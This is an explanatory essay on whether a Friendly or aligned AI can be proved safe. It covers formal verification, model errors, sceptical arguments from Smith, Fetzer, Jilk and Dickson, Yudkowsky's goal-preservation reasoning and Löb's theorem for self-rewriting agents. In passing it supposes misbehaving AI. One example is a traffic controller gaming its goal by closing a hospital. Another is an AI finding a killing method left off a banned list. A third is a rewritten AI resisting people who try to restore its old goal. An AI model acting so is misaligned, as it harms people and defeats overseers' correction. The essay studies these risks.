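# Can a Friendly AI be provably safe when its real-world consequences cannot be fully known in advance?

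## What a proof about a machine establishes

Friendly AI is an older name for a very capable artificial intelligence that reliably has good effects on humanity. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he applied it to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such systems had to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions". This definition concerns behaviour and leaves the inner design open. It also includes machines far more capable than humans, so Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs.

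Most researchers now write "aligned AI" instead of "Friendly AI". A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the word to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of "the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky took it up in 2015, and it spread widely from 2018. The reference entry *AI alignment* compares aligning an AI to pointing a rocket in a direction, and gives "Friendly AI" as another name for the same research problem. The newer word is ambiguous. Some writers call an AI aligned when it has good aims, and others only when good results follow. These differ because an AI with excellent aims can still do damage if its picture of the world is mistaken. Anyone who wants to prove an AI aligned therefore has to choose which of the two to prove.

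Whether an AI's actions have good results depends on facts its designers may not know. Yudkowsky imagined a planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller there would send cars to whichever side has fewer accidents. Its programmers need not know which side that is, and in general they cannot list the right action for every situation in advance. A proof of safety would therefore have to cover situations that nobody has listed. Proofs about machines already do this, within limits that a very small machine can illustrate.

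### A heater that never passes 49 degrees

An electric heater warms a tank of water, which gains 2 degrees a minute while the heater is on and loses 1 degree a minute while it is off. Once a minute, a controller reads the temperature and sets the heater on or off for the next minute. It may choose "on" only at 47 degrees or below. The water starts at 49 degrees or below, and the owner wants it never to go above 49.

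Writing this as equations gives a *formal model*, a mathematical description of a system or its surroundings that is precise enough to prove theorems about. Let T be the temperature when the controller decides. A minute later the temperature is T + 2 if the heater was on and T − 1 if it was off, and the heater can be on only when T ≤ 47. The owner's wish becomes a *specification*, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Here the specification is that the temperature is at most 49 at every moment.

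The proof needs an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here we can use T ≤ 49.

- At the start, T ≤ 49 by assumption.
- Suppose T ≤ 49 and the controller turns the heater on. The rule then guarantees T ≤ 47, so the water climbs steadily to T + 2, which is at most 49.
- Suppose T ≤ 49 and the controller leaves the heater off. The water cools to T − 1, which is at most 48, and never rises on the way.

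Either way, the temperature stays at or below 49 for the whole minute, so T ≤ 49 still holds at the next decision. By induction, it always holds. If the rule had allowed heating at 48, the middle step would have failed, since 48 + 2 = 50.

The proof covers infinitely many histories, with any permitted starting temperature, any sequence of choices and any length of time. Nobody had to predict which history would occur. The controller may either heat or not at 45 degrees, and the proof holds for every controller that follows the 47-degree rule.

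*Formal verification* means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a formal model meets a specification. Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues, in *Safe Temperature Regulation* (2026), did this for the controller of a real heater, and put their theorem in a form that suits the tank too:

assumptions → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

"ctrl" is the controller's decision, and "plant" is the physics until the next decision. The asterisk means that the pair may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "in every possible run". For the tank, the assumption is that the water starts at 49 or below, and "safe" means that it stays there. Such a statement, once proved, is a *conditional guarantee* that the property holds if the assumptions do.

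Only the starting temperature stands to the left of the arrow. Everything else that the proof takes for granted is inside the model, in the numbers 2 and 1 and the once-a-minute clock, where it is easier to overlook:

- The sensor is accurate. If it reads a degree low, the controller can switch on at a true 48, and the water reaches 50.
- The heating rate is right. A heater that adds 3 degrees a minute takes the water from 47 to 50.
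- The controller is on time. If it leaves the heater on for 90 seconds, the water again goes from 47 to 50.
- The chip runs the program correctly and the switch works. If the switch sticks at "on", the water goes on heating.
- Nothing else warms the tank. With a fire next door, the water can pass 49 while the heater is off.

Each of these mishaps results from a *model error*, not a mistake in the proof. A model error is a difference between the formal model and the real system that affects whether the proved property holds in the real system.

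### Four places to look when a proved system fails

If an owner finds the water at 55 degrees, the proof, the specification, the model of the machine or the model of its surroundings may be wrong.

The proof itself can be wrong, because a person can slip in the algebra or a proof-checking program can have a bug, and the risk grows with the proof's length. Avra Cohn, who verified parts of a British microprocessor called Viper in the 1980s, reported in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that one group of those proofs took several million elementary steps, far more than anyone could read. Readers of such a proof have to trust the checker. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access), made their main proofs with a checker whose trusted part is deliberately small. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists two assumptions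 about the reasoning itself: that the underlying logic is consistent and that the checker handled this proof correctly. The developers think both are very likely true, and they advise worried readers to worry about the hardware and the unverified code instead. That advice seems right for any proof that a well-tested checker has accepted.

**The specification.** Proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as the seL4 developers put it. A controller that never switches the heater on meets the specification but leaves the owner with cold water. The fix is to require also that the water never fall below 40, to start it at 40 or above, and to allow "off" only at 41 or above. Since 41 is less than 47, the controller always has a permitted choice. But somebody had to notice the omission first, and the proof gave no hint of it.

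Even professionals get short specifications wrong. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the software writer Hillel Wayne specified a function that returns the item just before x in a list, or the last item if x comes first. His specification required x to come first whenever the answer equals the last item. But in the list a, r, x, r, the correct answer is r, which is also the last item, and x is third. Wayne noticed the mistake only when checking the article for errors. It only made the prover reject a correct program, whereas a specification that is too weak lets a bad program through.

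The difficulty is much greater for a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" in a quick summary, but a proof checker could not work with that phrase. He immediately added that it was meant for fellow humans and would not make sense to an early AI.

Cohn pointed out that logic applies to neither a physical chip nor a designer's intention. Verification relates a description of the chip to a description of the intention, and no proof can confirm that either description is accurate. While translating a diagram of the Viper chip into logic, Cohn swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible-looking results from the faulty version, and found the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection. Viper's top-level specification also did not mention resetting the chip, so no proof against that specification could establish that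 the chip reset properly.

The seL4 developers disclose such gaps. Their proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, leaves out about 1,200 lines of startup code, and assumes that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. They argue that more proving could in principle remove each of these gaps, but that some lowest-level assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to check those by other means.

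**The model of the surroundings.** Isasa and colleagues ran their verified controller on a real incubator, an insulated box whose air had to stay between 36.5 and 37.75 degrees. They fitted the model's parameters to measurements in two ways, and both times the air stayed within bounds. Then they introduced a 50% error in one parameter, the rate at which the box loses heat to the room, and the air left the safe range, although the controller design and its proof had not changed. This happened partly because the controller could not measure the heater's temperature and estimated it from the same model.

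A different error did no harm. When Isasa and colleagues nearly doubled the figure for how much heat the air in the box absorbs, the temperature stayed in range, as the theory predicted, because the switching rule does not use that figure. This is only a handful of short runs on one device, but it illustrates that a proof can show which inaccuracies matter. Working on the proof also exposed assumptions the researchers had made without noticing, such as that the heater was powerful enough to start getting warmer the moment it came on. They could not complete the proof until they wrote that assumption down.

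Measurement is needed to tell whether a model fits. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes verification, which derives a property from a model and stated operating conditions, from validation, which compares those conditions with the ones found in experiment, to within a set tolerance. The property carries over only if the conditions match. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that uses a verified model to derive a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. On the tank, a monitor would check that the water cools by one degree in each minute the heater is off, and would raise an alarm if it warmed instead. The monitor would therefore detect the heat from the fire next door, but the controller could not stop the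 warming because the heater is already off.

### Proofs and tests

The usual alternative to proof is testing, but there can be too many cases to test. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a machine that multiplied numbers of 27 binary digits. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying them all would take about 30,000 years. Dijkstra therefore concluded that tests can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. He proposed looking inside the mechanism and reasoning that if certain cases work, all the others must.

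The tank shows how testing can miss a whole class of cases. Suppose a programmer mistypes the rule so that the controller may heat the water at any temperature up to 47.4 degrees. A tester simulates the tank from every whole-number temperature between 30 and 49. Since the water only ever gains 2 degrees or loses 1, every later reading is also a whole number, and the controller never reads a temperature between 47 and 47.4. The simulation can run for a year without a failure. The proof fails in one line, because heating from 47.4 degrees brings the water to 49.4, which is above the limit of 49.

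Tests on the real tank cover only a few cases, whereas the proof covers every case of the tank as described. However, the tests use the actual sensor, heater and room, so they can expose a wrong heating rate that algebra could not reveal. Wayne also points out that a little testing may find a real bug, whereas a little proving often yields nothing, or a false alarm about a case that cannot arise.

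### The question, stated precisely

"This AI will be good for humanity" cannot be a theorem as it stands, because its terms have no formal definition. A theorem would have to look like the one about the tank. Let M be a formal model of the AI, E a formal model of its surroundings, and S a specification. The theorem is then:

If the AI behaves as M describes, and its surroundings behave as E describes, then S holds in every run.

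Suppose someone proves that an AI satisfies a safety specification S, given a model M of the AI and a model E of the world. Harm can still occur, but only if the proof contains an error, S permits something harmful, M is wrong about the AI, or E is wrong about the world. The probability of harm, called the *residual risk*, is then at most the sum of the probabilities of those four failures, if such probabilities are meaningful at all.

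An engineer can keep it small for a tank by timing the heater and testing the sensor. Yudkowsky's examples of what a Friendly AI might do range from directing a city's traffic to managing all the matter in a solar system. Someone might write a usable E for the traffic. For the solar system, or for an AI that deals freely with people, companies and other machines, nobody has a complete E or an S that captures human benefit.

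Some researchers respond by choosing an S that concerns only what the AI tries to do, so that E matters less. Others keep harm in S and build their uncertainty into E, or limit proof to software and simple devices. All of them need to identify an M, E and S for which the theorem can be proved, with S still strong enough to be worth having. They also need evidence from outside the proof to justify believing that M, E and S are close enough to the truth.

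## The view that proofs cannot reach the real world

Sceptics about provable safety accept that people can prove theorems about formal models, but deny that anyone can show such a model to be accurate enough when the machine acts freely in the world. Computer scientists debated this in the 1980s in relation to ordinary programs and missile-warning systems, and many of their arguments reappear almost unchanged in discussions of AI.

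### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles on its way to the United States. The people who assessed the threat disbelieved the report because the system was new, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals, reflected from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

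Smith argued that designers first form a model of the situation, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and specification agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". If the model omits the moon, so does the specification, and the program can fully satisfy it while reporting a war when the moon rises. Simulation does not solve this problem, because programmers build the simulator from the same kind of model.

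Every model leaves things out, and Smith used the example of a refrigerator to show how hard it is to tell which omissions are harmless. A contract requires the inside temperature to stay between 3 and 6 degrees. One customer puts a running toaster inside and complains that the refrigerator gets too warm. Another turns it upside down or takes it into outer space. The supplier will say that nobody uses refrigerators like that, but the contract doesn't cover how people use them, and no list of misuses would be complete.

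The moon is an odd example of something unknowable, though, because astronomers can predict moonrise years ahead. The designers only had to think of it. Trials in real conditions often correct that kind of oversight, but better science does not. Smith himself relied on this point, arguing that people trust programs mainly because the programs have worked for a long time where they are used. The American missile-defence system then under discussion would have needed at least 10 million lines of code, and nobody could have tested it that way short of a nuclear war.

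Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that a specification can include its own conditions. If a system must do P when its hardware works, the specification can read "either the hardware has failed, or P". If P does not happen, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. A similar clause can cover human operators. Ladkin added that some programs need no simplified picture of the world. For example, whether a program computes greatest common divisors correctly is a purely mathematical question. But Ladkin found no such clause for mistakes about what the users wanted, and conceded that in Smith's own cases, the warning system and a machine that doses hospital patients, nobody may be able to settle precisely whether the specification matches the need. The specification of a Friendly AI raises the same difficulty.

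### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. A program running on a computer, however, causes physical events, and he held that people learn about causes from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing what programs will do was "not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer was arguing against Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it in any given environment.

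Ten computer scientists replied in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and said that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that his article had never called verification useless, and had only warned against pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. The dispute continued in an internet newsgroup, where Fetzer said in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990) that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. His opponent there, Charlie Martin, quoted books from 1982 and 1985 that already warned of faulty hardware and incomplete specifications. But Martin also reported that Hoare had said in print that a proved program needs no tests, a claim Martin called folly. So the view Fetzer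 attacked did have supporters, though fewer than his article suggested.

The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), identified the disagreement more clearly than either side had. All applied mathematics consists of theorems about models, and people are as confident in applying a theorem to the world as they are that the model fits it. If that undermined program verification, it would undermine engineering too, unless computers fit their models unusually badly. Barwise thought they fit unusually well, since people build them and know how they work. William Bevier and two colleagues had similarly argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter.

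Barwise wrote that showing a whole computer system does its job would require modelling its users, including what they believe about the program, what they want, and whether they can handle a mouse. He called modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. He also read Hoare's sentence in a way that fits both sides. Deduction can establish the consequences if "environment" means a mathematical description of the surroundings, but not if it means the surroundings themselves.

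Fetzer's argument is weak against M, the model of the machine, but strong against E, the model of its surroundings. Even people who had attacked Fetzer later made a point similar to the one about E. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later wrote in a column in the same journal that no complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems exist. The blogger egdaylight quotes the column.

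Computer scientists who verify software today mostly accept the point and continue their work. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer refutes only someone who would give up testing altogether. The seL4 developers still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. That seems a sufficient answer for an operating-system kernel, because engineers can run the tests and fix the faults they find.

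### The argument turned on AI

Yudkowsky's proposals drew the same objection around 2010. When an interviewer asked the AI researcher Stan Franklin whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before building a general intelligence, Franklin answered, "Proofs occur only in mathematics." A commenter on LessWrong agreed and compared the project to proving that a system of government will never ruin the economy. The AI was supposed to learn nearly all its values from the outside world, where, the commenter said, one cannot even prove that the shop still has shampoo. Another commenter pointed out that physicists revise their theories, so a proof about a physical computer might fail if the physics it relied on were revised. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the proofs concerned whether an AI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself, a narrower question than whether everything would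 go well.

Put as strongly as possible, the sceptics' argument is this:

1. A proof establishes a property of a formal description.
2. A proved property holds of a real machine in real surroundings only if the description fits them in every respect on which the proof depends.
3. No proof can establish that fit. Only observation can support it, and observation never excludes a surprise.
4. The safety people want from a Friendly AI concerns what happens in the world, so the description has to include the AI's surroundings.
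5. For a very capable AI those surroundings contain a great deal that nobody knows or can find out in advance.
6. Therefore nobody can prove that such an AI is safe.

The premise about what nobody knows runs together several kinds of ignorance, and they matter differently to a proof.

A proof about the real world may depend on laws that people don't know. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provable safety, argues that physics is not the obstacle, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience. One critic answered that nobody has worked out how water freezes from the Standard Model alone, and that engineers get their working rules by measuring. Another commenter thought that a computer of unlimited power would get the freezing point right. Both may be correct, but neither point helps with psychology or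 economics, which have no comparable theory.

An AI's designers may know the relevant physical laws but lack the measurements needed to predict what will happen. A weather forecaster has good equations for air and water but cannot measure every gust, and small errors in the starting data grow. Better instruments help, and so does a margin for error if the errors stay within it.

The outcome may also depend on what other people and machines will do. In the forum debate over Omohundro's ideas, a supporter of verified software gave an example that involves no physics. A program sends ordinary requests over the internet, and one sequence of them happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in an old database server. To rule this out, the prover would need a description of every program that the first one might interact with. People add a further difficulty, because some of them will be looking for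 the case that the model left out. Choices that have not yet been made cannot be measured, so a proof has to cover every choice that others could make.

### Good intentions

David Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gave the argument a mathematical form. An agent acts, receives a perception, acts again, and so builds up a history. Let G be the set of good histories. The agent passes if, after any history in G, its next action leads to another history in G, whatever it then perceives. This is the heater's invariant again, with G in place of "at most 49 degrees". An agent can pass only if every good history leaves it at least one action that is good whatever follows. (Jilk's own formula is slightly too weak, because it lets the right action depend on a perception that arrives only afterwards.)

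Jilk showed that no automatic procedure can decide for every agent whether it passes, but this doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent. Jilk also considered a filter that blocks every action outside G, the set of permitted actions, and thought it would be fairly easy to build and verify if a computer can check whether an action is in G. Writing G is the hard part. People care about outcomes, so someone has to work out which actions lead to good ones, and that takes a model of the world. Jilk concluded that an absolute guarantee of good outcomes would need a complete model, including human psychology if the AI deals with people.

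One response is to prove something about the AI's intentions rather than about outcomes. Jilk objected by imagining an AI with a small module that reports whether the AI will choose a good action, and a programmer who makes the module always report "good". Anyone can prove that the module does this, but the rest of the AI could still do anything. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, used a similar construction to argue that Fetzer was wrong to call verification impossible. Every program provably satisfies a specification that is true whatever happens, though such a proof guarantees nothing about what the program will do. Proofs become more useful, but harder to get, as specifications move from these empty cases toward real outcomes.

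Real designs have more substance than Jilk's module. In one type, engineers verify a logical decision-maker but not the software that interprets images and moves the limbs. Jilk objected that this still checks only intentions. If designers give an AI the rule "never kill a human" and define "kill" as a list of weapons and poisons, the list will be incomplete, and an AI with something to gain from a death may find a method not on it. If they instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", they have to define "cause".

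But Jilk demands more than a proof needs. The proof about the heater used only a limit on how much the water warms in a minute, not a complete model of water. An incomplete model can still support a guarantee, as long as it allows for everything the real system does. Verification researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. The difficulty for AI is finding limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful. It is easy to check that the water gains at most 2 degrees a minute, but not to check a limit on what a million people might do after talking to a machine.

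### Dickson's five challenges

The longest recent statement of the sceptical case is a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, which criticises two proposals. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI, while David Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking an AI against a world model and a specification of harm. Dickson begins by arguing that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so somebody would already be selling such proofs if they were remotely practical.

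Dickson's main comparison is with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to prove that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs. They did not prove that the craft would land, or even that a short circuit or a defective transistor would not stop the software. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson stresses the remaining 80% of the risk, but a reduction of ten percentage points would still be valuable for an expensive mission, and the software is the part that can be proved correct.

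The essay then sets out five challenges. The first is the gap between symbols and the things they represent. Dickson uses self-driving cars to show that this gap persists even where there are strong incentives to close it. Companies have spent millions of dollars on the safety of these cars, and lives depend on it. Engineers verify properties of the models on board, but those models only roughly approximate the road, and no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

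Complexity is the next obstacle. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating one body for a year would take roughly a billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were no bigger. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the modeller would not even know which minds to simulate, since a user can post an answer anywhere. True statements can also mislead people when taken out of context, so it is unclear what the specification should forbid.

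Even if somebody had the simulator, it would need starting data. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, after several years of work that produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes, and people still have to correct the maps by hand.

These figures are evidence against predicting a whole organism exactly, but few proofs about machines need anything close to that level of detail. An engineer can certify a bridge without simulating its atoms. Dickson has to show that no coarser model would be enough, which is more plausible for viruses and persuasion than for locks and computer chips.

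Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI itself will supply what is missing. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proving theorems but doubted that it would help with models and measurements, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. An AI at the level of a human expert would add more of the same labour, and help from a far more capable AI would come too late. AI systems have since become far better at proving theorems, but this does not answer Dickson's objection, because a faster prover still needs true premises.

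Dickson's last challenge is that anyone can check a proof, but the buyer of a machine also needs to know that it is the machine described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden way in. Checking this may require taking the machine apart. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all, so Dickson expects any guarantee about deployed systems to require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

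### The missing premise

The numbered argument correctly shows that every theorem about the world depends on conditions, and hardly anyone in these disputes denies this. The same is true of structural calculations for bridges and aircraft, which nobody considers worthless. To conclude that guarantees about a very capable AI are worth little, a sceptic must also argue either that nobody can get good enough evidence that the conditions hold, or that the conditions anyone can check do not address most of the danger.

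Franklin's remark contains no such premise, and Fetzer explicitly accepted verification as applied mathematics. Smith offers one for systems that nobody can test under real conditions. That premise also applies to any AI whose first serious failure could not be repaired, but not to one that its makers can test, monitor and switch off. Jilk's premise is that we can infer little about outcomes from the properties that can be proved, and that agents restricted enough for a proof would no longer be generally intelligent. But Jilk's paper is mainly about the language of certainty, and Jilk grants that careful design can improve the odds.

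Dickson relies on both forms of the premise and adds that an estimate is much less interesting than a guarantee, which is sometimes true. If a machine does something terrible in 1% of its uses, and the uses are independent, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in the first hundred. An estimate of one in a billion would be very interesting, so much depends on whether anyone can justify a number that low. The software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds also doubts the proofs, and would base safety on tests and evidence-based arguments.

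Omohundro replies that Dickson looks at the wrong machines. Engineers don't have to verify an arbitrary drone or program, because they can design new ones with the proof in mind. Omohundro admits that the rarity of such proofs so far is some evidence that they are difficult, but attributes much of that rarity to the labour involved, which he says AI will reduce. This is persuasive for the parts that engineers design, but it doesn't extend to things they don't design, such as the weather or the customers. Omohundro's own aim is mostly to protect software, chips and other infrastructure against attack by AI.

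One commenter on the essay thought Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims was fairly reasonable, if uncharitable, but complained that Dickson then treats the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same. The commenter also objected that Dickson replaces modest proposals with more ambitious ones, for instance by responding to a plan to check narrow questions about DNA orders with the argument that simulating a body is impossible. The complaint has some force, because Dickson says that the advocates mostly promise failure rates of zero, yet quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as wanting to keep a risk below "a conservatively specified bound", which is a different promise. Dickson's objections about models and data still apply, because anyone calculating a bound on risk also has to use a model.

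## The view that one can prove what an AI will try to do

Yudkowsky answered the sceptics by changing what the theorem is about. In an early essay, *Knowability of FAI* (Friendly AI), he proposed to prove that if all the transistors in a chip work correctly, the AI running on it "will always try to be Friendly". The theorem would cover how the AI searches for actions, but not whether those actions succeed. M would describe the chip and the program, S would describe the search, and E would almost disappear because the search takes place inside the chip.

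Yudkowsky pointed out that no proof could rule out cosmic rays hitting all the transistors at exactly the wrong time and overwriting the program with a hostile one. So he agreed with the sceptics that nobody can prove a good outcome, but unlike them he thought a proof of the AI's aims would still be worth having.

### What "try" has to mean

A proof needs a precise definition of "trying." Yudkowsky said this definition would have to be the complete criterion by which the AI chooses its actions, including how the AI learns a model of reality from experience and how it identifies the things in that model that its goal refers to. His traffic controller example shows why each part is needed.

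The controller has to learn which side of the road has fewer accidents. A controller that ignored every accident report could still act on "the best of its knowledge" while sending cars to the side with more accidents, so the definition has to include a standard for learning.

The controller also has to connect its goal to what it has learned. The goal concerns injured people, but the controller receives camera images and hospital records. If it takes "injured person" to mean an entry in those records, it can do very well at its goal by closing the hospital. It also has to choose the action its model predicts will injure the fewest people. If it picks actions by some other rule, it isn't trying to prevent injuries, even if it learns well and understands what an injury is.

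This definition applies to the process that selects the AI's actions, so it excludes Jilk's module that always reports good intentions. But it is very demanding, because the designers have to prove the theorem before the AI has learned anything, when they don't yet know which concepts it will use to describe the world. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later posts encountered this problem while sketching an AI with a fixed decision rule and changeable beliefs. The AI's top goal would make sense only in terms of certain beliefs, and those beliefs could change, so the goal could keep the same wording but come to mean something else.

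### Ten thousand rewrites

Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to improve its own program many times over, and this is the main reason he wanted proof and not just careful testing. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and that each rewrite independently preserves its goal with probability 0.999. The probability that all of them do is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000. For a 99% chance that the goal survives, each rewrite would have to preserve it with a probability of about 0.999999.

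Errors in a proof's assumptions don't accumulate in this way. Yudkowsky explained why in a September 2005 mailing-list comment. He wrote that certainty is not the critical property of a proof, since the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure." *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, later published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded, reproduces the comment in a footnote.

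Consistent axioms can still be false, so in his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky asks for axioms that are true. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms describe the chip wrongly, the 10,000 proofs may all be worthless together, but the risk from that source is still 5% after the last rewrite. By then, the risk from independent errors is close to 100%.

The argument holds only while the assumptions stay the same. If the AI moves to a new kind of chip, someone has to check a new description of the chip, and each check can go wrong separately. Yudkowsky allowed for this by limiting the argument to early stages of development, when the AI rewrites itself in "the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip".

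The multiplication also assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. A company can withdraw a bad update to a word processor, but a rewrite that changes an AI's goal is harder to undo, because the new version has no reason to restore the old goal and may resist people who try to. Still, people could keep the old version and the power to restore it, and an AI that couldn't reach the necessary confidence could make fewer rewrites. The case for proof is therefore strongest for a machine that has to rewrite itself very often, without supervision, in ways that could change its goal.

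### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe an AI that could use proofs to approve rewrites of itself. They called such agents *tiling* agents, because each version approves a successor with the same goal and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They also required that the old version be able to approve the new version without predicting its actions, since an AI that could foresee everything its successor would do would already be as capable as the successor. The old version therefore has to rely on general facts about how the new one decides.

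To see the problem in the heater example, suppose the old controller has no 47-degree rule. It reasons in a formal system T, which contains arithmetic and the equations for the tank. It switches the heater on only after finding a proof in T that doing so is safe, meaning that the water stays at or below 49 degrees. An engineer offers a replacement that follows the same policy in T but finds proofs much faster. The old controller will accept the replacement only if it can prove that everything the replacement does is safe.

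1. The old controller reads the replacement's program and proves that if the replacement heats the water at temperature t, then T proves "heating at t is safe".
2. It needs to prove that if the replacement heats the water at temperature t, then heating at t is safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs a general principle: whenever T proves "heating at t is safe", heating at t really is safe.

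The principle looks harmless, since the old controller already acts on whatever T proves. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can almost never prove such a thing about itself. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A proof system T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that a proof system therefore cannot establish its own reliability on a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

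If the old controller could prove the general principle, it could prove it for t = 49 degrees, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that heating at 49 is safe. But T also proves that heating at 49 brings the water to 51. T would then be inconsistent and could prove anything, so its proofs would be worthless. So if T is consistent, the old controller can't prove the principle and has to reject a replacement that follows exactly the same policy.

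The theorem has a short proof. It uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L in T that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Reason inside T, and suppose □L. Then T proves L, which amounts to □L → φ. T also proves □L, because whenever T proves a sentence it can prove that it does. Putting these together, T proves φ.
3. That is □φ, and the assumption turns it into φ. So T has shown that □L implies φ.
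4. But "□L implies φ" is just what L amounts to, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L, and with the result of step 3 it proves φ.

Some critics of MIRI suggested requiring a proof of safety for every proposed rewrite. The old controller already follows that policy. It can approve a replacement that uses the fixed 47-degree rule, because the proof from the tank involves temperatures, not provability, and works as before. The difficulty is with successors whose decisions rest on proofs the old controller hasn't seen, and a successor that reasons better than its predecessor will often rely on such proofs.

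### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a sequence of formal systems. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, since Löb's theorem restricts only what a system can prove about itself. But each successor reasons in a weaker system than the last, and after five handovers the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve any successor. The designers would have to decide in advance how many rewrites the AI may ever need. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions in which the descent never ends, but they acknowledge in their abstract that these only partially address the underlying puzzles.

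The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different restriction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). In Weaver's scheme, the new agent may think but not act. The old agent then has to decide only whether to accept the new agent's verdict on a particular action, rather than affirm that every judgement the new agent might make is correct. Weaver had a logic that could handle that decision. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting part of the program off limits, so that the machine could never improve that part or correct a mistake in it.

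The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. A logic of knowledge usually includes the principle that whatever an agent knows is true (□φ → φ for every φ), so by Löb's argument the agent would know everything, including contradictions. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this obstacle and still give a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief. Any logic that avoids it this way has to weaken at least one principle the argument uses, so an agent built on it loses some inferences that people ordinarily take for granted.

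Another approach is to use probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this to prove that some agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

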